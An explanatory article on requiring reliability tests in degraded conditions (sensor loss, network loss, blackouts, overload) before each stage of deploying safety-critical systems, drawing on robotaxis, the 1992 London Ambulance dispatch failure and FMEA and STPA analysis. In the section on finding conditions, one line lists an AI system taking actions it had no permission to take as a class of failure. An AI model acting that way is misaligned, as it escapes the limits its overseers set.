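# Gating the staged deployment of safety-critical systems on reliability tests in degraded conditions

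## What a gate on degraded-condition tests is

Developers of systems that can injure people often release them in steps, such as twenty vehicles before two thousand, or one hospital ward before the whole hospital. A gate on degraded-condition tests is a rule, set in advance, that a step may not begin until the system has passed reliability tests in degraded conditions, such as a failed sensor, a lost network, a blackout or a surge in demand. The case for such a rule is that a trial in ordinary conditions can run for months without encountering the condition in which the system is most likely to do harm.

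### The basic terms

A safety-critical system, such as an insulin pump, is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Knight's *Safety Critical Systems* uses nearly the same definition and lists medical devices, aircraft flight control, weapons and nuclear systems. NASA's definition is broader and also includes mission failure, so an uncrewed space probe can qualify. According to IEEE's explainer *Safety Critical*, systems with this label face special requirements for development, verification and the reliability evidence that a developer must produce before deployment.

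Staged deployment means releasing a system in steps of growing exposure, with each step limiting how many units operate, where, for what hours or with which functions. California's permits for driverless vehicles, for example, require a company to test with human safety drivers and then without them before it can deploy. According to CCJ's trade-press report *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, a company must log 50,000 test miles for light vehicles or 500,000 for heavy trucks before moving to the next phase.

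A gate is a rule, set in advance, that a deployment stage may not begin until specified evidence has been produced and accepted. For example, a driverless shuttle might not be allowed to carry passengers until it has come safely through a set number of deliberate network losses. The rule should be set early because a company with vehicles ready to deploy has an incentive to accept a middling result. Limits that a regulator imposes after trouble are not gates, though they may restrict the same things. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, an announcement from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, lists powers to restrict a manufacturer's fleet size, locations, speed and operating weather when public safety requires it. A gate can use the same four limits to define a stage before anything has gone wrong. The capability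 thresholds that AI companies set for their models are a different kind of gate, because they are triggered when a model gains a dangerous ability rather than when it fails to perform a required function.

A system is in a degraded condition when part of it, its support or its surroundings works worse than expected in normal operation. For example, an ambulance dispatch system is in a degraded condition on a night when calls triple.

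The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, hours and other conditions for which engineers designed an automated system. A shuttle's domain might be dry weather, streets with a 30 mph limit, and the hours from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines the term similarly. Degraded conditions can occur within the domain, as when a camera fails on a clear morning, or take the shuttle outside it, as when sudden fog sets in. A test plan needs to include both kinds.

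A safe state is one that the system can enter and hold after a fault without unacceptable risk. For automated vehicles, it is usually called a "minimal risk condition", which the California DMV defines as a stable, stopped condition that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Other machines need different safe states. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone for inspecting underground mines, where there is no GPS. The project's engineers worked on a return-to-home function, in which the drone retraces its path and lands, because stopping in mid-air would not be an adequate response to a lost signal.

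### Broken, degraded, or cut off

When a robotaxi stands still at a junction, its computer may have crashed, it may have stopped because its cameras were impaired, or nothing may be wrong with it. People tend to call all three "failure", but a different test would have caught each one.

Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines "down state" as the state of an item that cannot perform as required because of an internal fault or preventive maintenance. The dead computer is in this state. To test this case, engineers break the component on purpose and check whether the vehicle reaches its safe state.

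An item in a degraded state still works, but less well. Electropedia's *degraded state* (2015) adds that the reduced performance must still be acceptable, and that the limit of what is acceptable depends on the user's needs. An item can enter this state through a partial failure, which Electropedia's *partial failure* (2015) describes as the loss of some but not all required functions. For example, a car might lose one of several cameras and continue driving slowly.

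In California's testing rules, by contrast, a "system failure" is a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its share of the driving, and California DMV includes cases in which the driving is only "degraded or inhibited". The slow car with the missing camera could therefore be acceptable under one definition and a reportable failure under the other. Neither usage is wrong, but whoever writes a gate has to say whether slow driving counts as a failure, or the developer and the regulator will count the same test differently.

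A machine can also be in working order when its surroundings have failed. Electropedia's *externally disabled state* (2024) gives the example of a washing machine in a power cut, which cannot wash but is not down, because the missing resource lies outside it. Under Electropedia's *up state* (2015), a lack of external resources may likewise prevent operation without changing the item's own status. This distinction is sensible for repair records but misleading in a gate, because a developer who logs only internal faults can show a clean record for a fleet that stopped working whenever the power went out.

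The San Francisco blackout of December 2025 came close to this. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the robotaxi company's own account, reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the Saturday. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. With signals out across the city, a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage had also knocked out cellular networks, and put more emphasis on the danger of robotaxis losing contact with their remote staff. Both accounts place the problem in the systems and conditions around the vehicles, not in their hardware.

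The backlog appeared because many cars requested help at once, so a test with one car at one dark signal would probably not have revealed it. A useful test of failed surroundings has to take the outside resource away from many units together, or at least simulate the load they would create. The blackout also shows a limit of safe states. One stopped car is a nuisance, but Axios raised the prospect of hundreds of stopped robotaxis getting in the way after an earthquake, flood or fire.

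### Reliable on average, unreliable in a rare condition

Reliability is the probability that a system does what is required, for a stated time or number of demands, in stated conditions. Electropedia's *reliability* (2015) lists mode of operation, stress levels, environmental conditions and maintenance among these conditions. Changing any of them changes the probability. A second entry, Electropedia's *reliability* as a mathematical measure, writes the probability as R(t1, t2), for the interval from t1 to t2, and records a usual assumption that the item can perform as required when the interval begins. A degraded-condition test, however, may begin with a sensor that has already failed. Its result therefore measures something different from reliability in ordinary conditions, and any average of the two should state how often each condition occurs.

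For example, suppose a driverless shuttle has one harmful failure in every 100,000 hours of normal operation, but also has one in every five network losses. Its reliability is about 99.99 percent over a ten-hour shift with the network up, but 80 percent when the network is lost. The probability of a harmful failure given that the condition has arisen is called the conditional failure probability, and here it is one in five.

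The overall failure rate depends on how often the network drops. If f is the number of network losses per hour of operation, and the losses are short enough to ignore their length, then

failures per hour = 1/100,000 + f × 1/5

| Average time between network losses | Average time between failures, all causes | Share of failures that occur in a network loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | about 4,800 hours | 95% |
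| 10,000 hours | about 33,000 hours | 67% |
| 100,000 hours | about 83,000 hours | 17% |

The shuttle is the same in every row. When network losses are rare, its average is nearly as good as its record in normal conditions, so the average barely reflects the weakness. If the operator moves the shuttle from a city with a steady network to a valley with a patchy one, the average time between failures can fall from 83,000 hours to 4,800 with no change to the software. An average from the first stage of release is therefore a poor forecast for a later stage in a different place. The conditional figure is a better forecast, as long as network losses in the new place resemble those in the test.

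A long trial in ordinary service may also miss the problem. With the figures in the bottom row, and if network losses arrive at random, a trial of 100,000 hours has a 37 percent chance of encountering no losses and an 82 percent chance of ending without a failure from that cause. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) concluded in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that random testing may rarely encounter the conditions that account for most of the risk, so testers should concentrate on those conditions and create them deliberately.

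The average also leaves out timing. Five hundred of these shuttles in normal service would have a failure about every 200 hours, or roughly every eight days, and a recovery crew could deal with each as it came. In a city-wide network loss, about a hundred of them would fail together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event makes many units, or a unit and its backup, fail at the same time. The one-in-five figure is the same whether the hundred failures happen together or years apart, which is one reason a gate for a large fleet cannot rely on tests of a single vehicle.

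Good conditional figures need the right denominator. Pan and colleagues examined 479 disengagements, or exits from autonomous mode, by four companies' test vehicles in California between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies ranked differently by raw counts than by disengagements per mile. For a degraded condition, the denominator is the number of times the condition arose, which developers do not always record. Waymo's 7,000 dark signals are such a denominator, but calculating a failure probability also requires a count of the crossings that went wrong. Without such counts, the evidence is mostly impressions. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, for example, the motoring journalist Hogan judged that the cars handled normal road conditions well but had trouble with unexpected ones.

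### The parts of a gate

Every gate has six parts, whether or not its authors have written them all down. The invented shuttle can serve again.

- The condition tested has to be specific. "Total loss of mobile data while the shuttle carries passengers at up to 30 mph" is a condition that two laboratories could reproduce. "Poor connectivity" would let the developer choose the mildest case. Finding and ranking the conditions is a job of its own.
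- The pass mark is the reliability required, together with the statistical confidence at which the developer must show it. For the shuttle it could be a conditional failure probability below one in 100, at 95 percent confidence. It needs a definition of failure beside it, which settles for instance whether a shuttle that stops safely but blocks a tram line has passed.
- The evidence accepted is the kind of test that counts: on a track or in simulation, by the developer or by an outside laboratory, and on which version of the system. Evidence also goes out of date. Pan and colleagues hold that it stays valid only while the system and its operating conditions are materially unchanged, and that engineers must retest whatever a change affects.
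- Somebody decides. This should be a named official or body with the authority to say no, and preferably not the manager whose launch date depends on the answer.
- A pass permits one stage and no more. Here that might be 20 shuttles in one district, in daylight.
- A failure forbids something definite. The shuttles carry no passengers without an attendant on board until a corrected version has passed the whole test, including the trials that the old version got through.

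Real gates rarely specify all six equally well. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* is clear about who decides and what a refusal does, since no manufacturer may deploy on public roads until the department has approved its application. It is also clear about the evidence, which for an ordinary light vehicle includes 50,000 test miles across the intended operational design domain, a year of records on collisions and braking events, and a description of the safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

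The pass mark is much harder to find. The 50,000 miles measure exposure and come with no maximum number of failures, and the manufacturer itself certifies that it is satisfied the vehicles are safe. California DMV requires the applicant to identify the weather, traffic and other conditions in which its vehicles cannot operate reliably, and to explain how the vehicles will react to them. For vehicles without a driver, it also requires a description of the backups in case the communication link is lost or degraded. The safety case must cover the manufacturer's tests of whether operations tolerate delays on that link. These requirements are sensible, but a description of a backup does not give the probability that it will work.

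## When the first release should wait for the test

Before a shuttle carries its first passenger, the developer can test the backup by deliberately cutting the communication link, or rely on a written description of the backup. Which the developer should do depends on what else would protect people if the backup failed.

A developer with an untested degraded condition on its list has four options:

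- It can release and learn, which means putting a few units into service, recording what goes wrong and correcting it.
- It can release with the condition excluded, for instance by running a shuttle only on streets with strong mobile coverage.
- It can release with a human backup, such as an attendant on board.
- It can hold the release until the system has passed a test in that condition.

Release and learn suits systems whose early mistakes do little harm. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, note that early experiments with AI control of spacecraft concentrated on attitude, the direction in which the craft points. A mistake could turn the solar panels away from the sun, but engineers can manage that risk more easily than the risk of a craft moving off course. *The Impact of Operational-Data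 Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version of this option, "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer starts from cautious assumptions and calculates a lower bound on the chance that the system will operate without failure for a limited time. Early stages keep the risk small, and each stretch of safe operation raises the bound.

Hospitals can often use a human backup. Farrell and colleagues describe DAISY, an experimental triage system for emergency departments, which suggests diagnoses and investigations but leaves the final judgement to a clinician.

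### Safe states, withdrawal and scale

Releasing a system first and learning from its faults is a poor choice when the system has no safe state, because a fault goes on doing harm until somebody takes over. For example, an ambulance dispatch system that loses half its data can't simply stop, as a shuttle can pull over when it loses its network, because people still need ambulances.

The system also has to be able to reach a safe state in time, so the operator should compare how long it takes to notice the condition and withdraw with how long the condition takes to become dangerous. If fog takes twenty minutes to close in, and the operator needs five minutes to notice it and thirty to bring the shuttles in, the last of them will drive in thick fog for fifteen minutes. Runtime monitors, which are programs that check a system against its requirements while it operates, can shorten the time to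 notice. Farrell and colleagues report that, in a project on a robotic arm for capturing space debris, such monitors could detect faults that engineers had injected. In the same experiments, some requirements that looked satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

Whether the first release should wait also depends on who bears the risk. Passengers can choose whether to join a trial, but a cyclist beside the shuttle or a patient whose ambulance is stuck behind it cannot. The passengers' consent therefore does little to justify a release that puts other people at risk.

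The number of units matters most for the human backup, which may work well for one unit but be nearly useless when all of them need it. Suppose ten remote staff look after 500 shuttles, and each request for help takes two minutes. The staff can handle 300 requests an hour. On a normal day each shuttle asks once every four hours, which makes 125 requests an hour. In a city-wide disruption each might ask every ten minutes, which makes 3,000, or ten times what the staff can handle. Robotaxi requests backed up in a similar way during San Francisco's blackout of December 2025.

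Finally, the developer has to ask whether it can undo the release. An engineer can often restore the previous version of a program within an hour, but restoring the previous way of working takes much longer if the operator has reassigned the staff and thrown away the forms.

### What a clean pilot shows

Release and learn also assumes that the condition will arise while the developer is watching. If a condition arises at random, on average once every T months, the chance that it arises at least once in a pilot of t months is

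P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

If a condition arises on average once in three years, the chance that it occurs at least once during a six-month pilot is 1 − e^(−6/36), or about 15 percent.

| Average time between occurrences | Chance that it arises in a six-month pilot | Pilot length for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 99.8% | about 3 months |
| 1 year | 39% | about 3 years |
| 3 years | 15% | about 9 years |
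| 10 years | 5% | about 30 years |

A pilot without failures should therefore barely change anyone's opinion of how the system handles rarer conditions. Suppose an engineer thinks the system is equally likely to cope with the three-year condition or to always fail in it. After six months without a failure, the probability that it always fails drops from 50 percent to 46 percent. The evidence can be even weaker if the condition is seasonal, since a pilot from May to October provides no evidence about how the system handles ice.

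Adding vehicles makes a pilot more likely to encounter only those conditions that affect each vehicle separately. If each shuttle has a sensor failure once in three years, twenty shuttles will have about three between them in six months, and the chance of at least one is 96 percent. A city-wide blackout is just as rare with two thousand shuttles as with twenty. Running pilots in several cities would help if the cities do not share a power grid.

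Mileage alone is not enough either, because rare hazards can go undetected. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) imagine a developer that collects 100 million miles of road data for its simulations and drives another 10 million miles in tests. A hazard that arises once in 100 million miles has a 37 percent chance of being absent from the data and a 90 percent chance of being absent from the tests. One such hazard may not matter much, but with fifty of them, one will arise every two million miles on average.

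The 15 percent figure also supports going ahead with the pilot. If the condition probably won't arise during the pilot, it probably won't hurt anyone then either. A developer with twenty shuttles might reasonably accept that chance if a failure of all twenty would be tolerable. But when it asks to run two thousand, it cannot present a clean pilot as evidence that the shuttles are reliable in that condition. In that case, the test can wait until after the first stage but must come before the second.

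### The London Ambulance Service in 1992

On Monday 26 October 1992 the London Ambulance Service, then the largest in the world, switched to a new computer system for dispatching its ambulances. Response times lengthened so badly that by the next afternoon the service had returned to a partly manual method. On 4 November the computer crashed and its backup did not take over. The official account is South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993). The authority managed the service, but the three members of the inquiry team came from outside it.

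The service had already used something like a gate in the autumn of 1990, when it abandoned an earlier dispatch system, a project of about £7.5 million, because load tests showed that it would not cope with the likely demand. Managers then set a deadline of 8 January 1992 for a more ambitious replacement, and told suppliers who doubted the timetable that it was not negotiable.

The replacement missed the deadline, so the service introduced it in pieces during 1992, in what amounted to a nine-month pilot. Status reports from crews went missing, radio channels overloaded at shift changes, and the vehicle-tracking equipment sometimes gave the wrong location. An error in one formula made the software fail to identify every 53rd vehicle in the fleet. Staff could work around many of these faults because they had paper copies of each incident and could override the computer's choice of ambulance.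 The pilot therefore included plenty of bad data, but only while staff were able to correct it.

At 7 a.m. on 26 October the service took most of that protection away. According to South West Thames Regional Health Authority's inquiry team, these changes came in together:

- Managers rearranged the control room and separated the staff who allocated ambulances from the radio operators they had worked beside.
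- Staff stopped using paper records.
- One operation for the whole of London replaced three divisional ones.
- Allocators used only the ambulances that the computer proposed, and some call takers could dispatch an ambulance themselves if it was less than 11 minutes away.

Of the 1,513 problem reports, 81 were also still unresolved. Two of those were in a category that the service itself had defined as severe enough to prevent the system from working in operation.

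The software needed nearly perfect information about where each ambulance was and what its crew was doing. As calls increased during the morning, errors built up faster than staff could correct them. The computer sent two ambulances to the same incident or missed the closest one, which left fewer ambulances for the next call. It also produced exception messages, each flagging an inconsistency for a person to resolve. Unresolved messages generated more messages, the queue slowed the computer, and entries scrolled off the screen before anyone read them. Patients still waiting rang again, and the average time to answer a call peaked at around ten minutes.

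Two days after the launch, the Health Secretary, Virginia Bottomley, told the House of Commons that exceptional circumstances had caused the failures (Hansard, 1992). The figures in South West Thames Regional Health Authority's report do not support her. On both days the service carried fewer patients than its October average, and calls, adjusted for repeats, were only 6 percent above normal. The inquiry team concluded that the computer had not failed technically and had, overall, done what its designers intended. London therefore needed a test with a working computer, a full load and wrong inputs. The team thought engineers could have included a realistic number of location and communication failures in an automated test, but found no evidence that anyone had done so.

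The crash on 4 November had a different cause. Three weeks earlier, a programmer had accidentally left in code that used up a little of the server's memory each time the system dispatched a vehicle. Shortly after 2 a.m. the memory ran out. A second server should have taken over, but the supplier had set it up to do so only for the full paperless system, and by then staff had gone back to a version with printers. Nobody had tested how that version would handle a server failure, and there is no record of a test on the paperless one. Staff returned to pen and paper, and the disruption was small because it was a quiet hour.

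The inquiry team thought it unlikely that conventional testing would have found the memory fault. But a test of the backup did not have to find it. An engineer who switched off the main server would have seen that nothing took its place. Testing by condition has the considerable advantage that the developer does not need to foresee every cause of failure.

How much harm the two failures did is uncertain. Newspapers reported deaths, but according to South West Thames Regional Health Authority's report, no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused one. Even so, the service could have acted more safely on 25 October by keeping the paper records and the human override while it tested the system with bad data at full load. The inquiry team proposed much the same for the future, with the system introduced in phases, each proven before the next, and dispatch by call takers left until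 the end. The service would also still need to plan for losing the computer. London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year’s Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) concerns another such loss, by which time the service had several layers of contingency plans.

### The cost of waiting

The inquiry team expected the phased approach to take up to four years. During that time, London would depend on a paper system that everyone the team consulted considered inefficient. A slow system can harm patients too, so a gate that delays a better one can cause harm, even though nobody can identify the patients affected.

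In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017), researchers at the US policy research organisation RAND, argued that regulators should consider how safe automated vehicles will become as well as how safe they are at launch. In a companion report, *The Enemy of Good*, they used their model to estimate the harm from waiting. They compared allowing automated vehicles on sale when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer.

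RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) projects road deaths in the United States over several decades, using a model with eight variables for the safety and use of automated and ordinary vehicles. In most of the 500 scenarios, early release saved more lives than waiting in the near term, and waiting never saved more lives over the long term.

One pair of scenarios shows how this result arises. In the early case, vehicles go on sale in 2020 when they are 10 percent safer than human drivers, become about 90 percent safer by 2035, and account for 80 percent of all miles after forty years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the late case, vehicles go on sale in 2040 when they are nearly perfect, and they spread faster, reaching 80 percent of miles in thirty years. They save 580,000 lives by 2070. The difference of about half a million lives comes mostly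 from the twenty-year delay.

This is a serious argument, and it is reason enough to reject any rule that demands near-perfection before deployment can begin. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was then president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and states that neither he nor his employers influenced the report. Readers can in any case judge the reasoning for themselves. It depends on an assumption, identified by Koopman and Wagner, that the vehicles' safety at launch is known. In practice a developer has an estimate with wide error bars, and a car that it believes to be 10 percent safer than a human driver may be more dangerous. RAND also acknowledges that there was no accepted way to tell whether a car had reached a given level of safety.

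Koopman and Wagner describe a circular problem, in which only large-scale deployment can settle how safe the cars are, but the uncertainty makes deployment hard to justify. Instead of waiting for certainty, they recommend testing as much as is practicable, releasing when the expected level of safety is acceptable, and then investigating every near miss. But they add that even a small pilot needs its own decision that the car is safe enough, and they reject low initial standards that rely on later updates to fix the bugs. Hobbs and colleagues describe the same problem for spacecraft, where operators will not trust a system without more testing but will not allow that testing until they trust it more. Their solution is to start on the ground, going from simulation to the flight processor, then to real sensors and actuators, and only then to orbit. A gate on degraded conditions can work in the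 same way, because a developer can produce the evidence it requires on a closed track by switching things off, without any experience of deployment.

The argument for early release is weaker still for rare conditions that strike a whole fleet. In RAND's account, vehicles improve because they drive more miles. But the number of city-wide blackouts depends on time rather than mileage, so a fleet ten times larger does not experience ten times as many. Early release therefore teaches the developer little about them, while each additional vehicle makes the eventual failure larger. RAND's scenarios also have individual consumers buying cars, but *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early 2026 Waymo had opened its robotaxi service to the public in ten US cities. In such a service, vehicles that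 share software and remote staff are concentrated in one place, which makes common-cause failures more likely.

Invented but plausible numbers show how far a rare condition can offset an average benefit. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, and a fleet of 2,000 robotaxis drives that distance in a year. If the robotaxis are 10 percent safer in ordinary conditions, they save 0.1 lives a year, or 0.3 over three years. If one blackout occurs in those three years and the stalled fleet delays ambulances long enough to cause a single death, that death outweighs the lives saved. If the robotaxis are 90 percent safer, they save 2.7 lives over the same period, well above the one lost. So the argument for early release still holds after counting rare conditions when the ordinary benefit is large, but it fails when the benefit is slight. *The Enemy of Good* would allow vehicles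 that are only 10 percent safer on the road.

The harm from a delay also depends on its length and on how many vehicles it holds back. For this fleet, a three-month hold would lead to between 0.025 and 0.23 additional deaths. If the hold delayed every automated vehicle in the country, RAND's figure of half a million lives over twenty years, spread evenly, would come to about 6,500 deaths for every three months. That estimate is crude, because the two scenarios also differ in how fast the vehicles spread. Still, it is a good reason to run the tests early, alongside other work, and to use an exclusion or a backup where either will do, but a weak reason to skip the test. RAND quotes Kalra's warning that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all. A public failure of the whole fleet at once seems likely to provoke such a backlash.

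### Excluding a condition that the system cannot recognise

Excluding the difficult condition from the first release looks like the easiest compromise, since the developer can start at once and deal with that condition later. This works well when a simple limit keeps the system away from the condition, so that the system doesn't have to recognise it. A shuttle that runs only from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. will not drive in the dark, and a shuttle confined to one district will not reach the tram crossing in the next.

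An exclusion such as "not in fog" is different, because somebody has to notice the fog. Let m be the probability that the system misses the condition and carries on, h the probability of harm if it does, and w the probability of harm while withdrawing. Then

harm per occurrence = m × h + (1 − m) × w

Suppose driving on in fog leads to harm one time in five, and withdrawing leads to harm one time in a thousand. If the shuttle fails to recognise fog one time in ten, the exclusion reduces the risk of harm from one in five to about one in fifty. If it fails half the time, the exclusion only halves the risk, to about one in ten. The developer therefore still needs a reliability test, but of how well the shuttle recognises fog.

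Recognition may also fail when it is most needed. A dirty camera detects pedestrians poorly and, for the same reason, may not detect haze. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) examines a car that sometimes overlooks a hazard and also has an imperfect driving policy, the software that decides how to respond. In the model, both failures occurred together much less often than the policy failed after the car had correctly detected the hazard. That result depends on parameters that made overlooking a hazard unlikely, and a developer cannot assume the same for a condition that blinds the sensors. Recognition is hardest for conditions that nobody has listed. According to Koopman and Wagner, one of the technology's basic uncertainties is how a car can detect that it has left its operational design domain when it meets something its designers did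 not foresee.

This problem has two reasonable remedies. The operator can use a source outside the vehicle, such as a weather station, a notice from the power company or a person at the roadside, and withdraw every unit when it gives a warning. Or the developer can test recognition directly, by creating the condition without alerting the system and counting how often it withdraws in time. If neither is possible, the exclusion cannot be relied on, and the developer should assume the release will include the condition.

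### A rule for the first stage

For each degraded condition in which the system could cause serious harm, the developer can go down this list and stop at the first step that applies.

1. Release and learn if there is a safe state that engineers have good reason to expect the system to reach, if a failure of every unit in the stage at once would be tolerable for bystanders as well as users, if the operator can quickly restore the previous arrangement, and if the condition will probably arise several times during the stage. If only the last requirement is missing, the first stage can go ahead, but the test must come before the second.
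2. Release with the condition excluded if the exclusion depends on a map, a clock or a physical limit. If it depends on recognition, the detector must first pass its own test, and withdrawal must take less time than the condition takes to become dangerous.
3. Release with a human backup if a drill has shown that the staff can take over from every unit in the stage at the same time, and if they keep the records and equipment they need to do it.
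4. Otherwise, hold the release until the system has passed the test in that condition.

| System and condition | What decides the matter | Option |
|---|---|---|
| 20 shuttles, one of several cameras fails | The shuttle can pull over, and about three such failures are likely in six months | Release and learn |
| 20 shuttles, icy roads | The operator can close the service for the winter | Exclude the condition |
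| 20 shuttles, city-wide network loss | An attendant in each shuttle has practised stopping it and driving it away | Human backup |
| 500 shuttles without attendants, city-wide network loss | Every shuttle needs help at once and the remote staff cannot reach them | Hold |
| Ambulance dispatch without paper records, bad location data at full load | There is no safe state, and the people at risk are patients who had no say | Hold |

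## Choosing the degraded conditions to test

A developer applies the first-stage rule to one degraded condition at a time, so it offers no protection against a condition missing from the list. To build the list, the developer has to find the conditions, rank them and decide which to test together.

Suppose an ambulance service gives its call takers an assistant built on a general-purpose AI model, which another company trains and runs on its own computers. The assistant reads a live transcript of each emergency call and the patient's medical record. It then suggests how urgent the case is and what to ask next, but the call taker makes the decision.

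### Five sources of degradation

Most degraded conditions come from one of five sources:

- Internal faults, where part of the system breaks. The transcription program might crash in the middle of a call.
- Poor inputs, where every part works but the information is missing, wrong or late. The assistant might receive the record of another patient with the same name.
- Failed infrastructure, such as the power supply, the mobile network or another company's computers.
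- Excess load. A motorway pile-up might bring forty calls in five minutes.
- Missing or overloaded human support. The only supervisor who remembers the old triage cards might be on holiday.

These sources help expose gaps in an existing list. Center for Auto Safety's *Computer-Driven Vehicle (CDV) Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025), from a US consumer group, has 34 yes-or-no questions for officials who approve driverless vehicles. Several concern whether the developer has shown that a vehicle stays safe without electrical power, connectivity, sensors or computing, or when something such as sudden weather takes it outside its operational design domain. These questions cover the first three sources at least in part, but none of the 34 covers excess load or remote staff who cannot keep up, which was the problem in San Francisco's blackout. The group offers the checklist to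 supplement a full safety evaluation, and an official who relied on it alone would miss that problem.

### Three ways of finding conditions

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the team starts by listing every component and each way it could fail. For each failure, the team records the effect on the whole system, the likely cause, the sign that would reveal it and the safeguard against it. For the assistant's connection to the model, the failures might be no answer, a late answer, a garbled answer and an answer meant for another call.

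In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan and colleagues adapt FMEA to AI by sorting failures into four levels:

- Technical components, such as the model, its data and its servers.
- The operational loop, in which the system chooses tools, checks results and decides when to stop. Endless retrying is a failure at this level.
- Conduct, which covers actions that the system had no permission to take.
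- Networks and governance, which covers errors that spread from one AI program to another or slip through weak oversight.

The entry for a failed tool lists timeouts and changed interfaces as causes and a spike in errors as the warning sign. One safeguard is a circuit breaker, which stops sending requests to a service that keeps failing.

FMEA is good at finding single faults. In London in 1992, an engineer filling in the entry for the backup server would have had to consider what would happen if it did not take over. FMEA is much weaker when harm arises without a broken part. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No part has obviously failed, so an analysis of one part at a time can easily miss the accident.

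Nancy Leveson of MIT developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for accidents of this kind. A team using STPA begins with the losses it wants to prevent, such as a patient dying because an ambulance came too late. It then draws a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. For example, the call taker sends the crew, the crew reports its position, and the assistant advises the call taker. For each action on the diagram, the team considers four ways the action could cause harm and looks for conditions that would lead to each.

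| How an action can cause harm | Example | Condition that could lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The call taker waits for a suggestion and sends no ambulance | Provider outage |
| Somebody takes it when it is wrong | The last free ambulance goes to a minor injury | Another patient's record |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The call taker upgrades a stroke to urgent after six minutes | Slow responses |
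| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The call taker hangs up on someone giving chest compressions before the crew arrives | Surge in calls |

STPA treats people, software and delays in the same way, so it is well suited to finding overload and missing human support. It would also have been suited to finding London's first failure, when a working computer dispatched ambulances using outdated positions. But it doesn't produce probabilities, and it can't reveal a dependence that the team left off the diagram. For example, if two model providers rent computers in the same building and nobody on the team knows it, the diagram will show them as independent backups.

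ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design is inadequate for the situation. Engineers first list the design's weaknesses, such as poor camera performance against a low sun. They then search for triggering conditions, circumstances that turn a weakness into a hazard, such as following a white lorry westwards at sunset. After testing those, they drive or simulate many other situations to look for triggers that nobody predicted. California requires developers to list the conditions in which their vehicles cannot operate reliably, which calls for a similar search.

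The same approach works for the triage assistant, whose main weakness is that it depends on the caller's words. Triggering conditions would include a caller who whispers because a burglar is in the house, a caller whose speech is slurred by a stroke, and a caller who describes a heart attack as indigestion. An FMEA would probably miss all three, because no component has failed in any of them.

ISO 21448 leaves component failures to other standards, and its search for triggering conditions is never complete. Past records also have gaps. Pan and colleagues note that counts of human drivers taking over from automated cars miss dangerous behaviour when nobody took over. A log of call takers overruling the assistant would likewise miss errors that nobody overruled. For a service that relies heavily on staff and outside companies, a team with time for only one full analysis should probably choose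 STPA, then add an FMEA of just the backups, since a backup can be broken for months before anyone needs it.

### Ranking by frequency, severity and detectability

FMEA teams traditionally score each condition from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores. The result can be misleading because a condition that kills people but is rare and easy to notice might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while a common nuisance scores 3 × 8 × 2 = 48.

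It is safer to sort by severity first. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) put each failure into one of four severity classes, from catastrophic to negligible, adapted from a US military safety standard. A person has to review anything in the top two classes. In 220 runs of an AI system that audits company accounts, this sent 243 findings to people and 10,210 less serious ones to automatic tracking. The documents were synthetic and most of the researchers work for an AI company, but the principle is equally useful for a list of conditions to test.

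In the same experiment, Boston and colleagues planted errors in some of the documents, but could not distinguish the results from those for clean documents because poor connections between the system's own parts masked the difference. A team should therefore get a system working in normal conditions before testing it in degraded ones.

Within a severity class, a rough estimate of annual harm gives a better order than multiplied scores. The team can take the earlier formula for excluding fog and multiply it by f, the number of times a condition arises in a year. Here m is the chance that staff fail to notice the condition in time, and h and w are the expected numbers of people harmed if staff miss it or if they switch to the backup:

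harm per year = f × (m × h + (1 − m) × w)

| Condition (invented figures) | f | m | h | w | People harmed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider outage, staff in practice | 20 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.05 | 1.4 |
| Provider outage, staff out of practice | 20 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.5 | 10.3 |
| Silent change that makes the model underrate strokes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5 | 0.05 | 4.1 |

In this example, outages are more than twenty times as frequent as silent changes, but they do less harm as long as staff can work without the assistant, because everyone notices a blank screen. If staff are out of practice, outages do more harm. The ranking therefore depends heavily on w, which a drill can measure. Until then the figures are guesses, and the team should use them to decide what to test first, not to remove severe conditions from the list.

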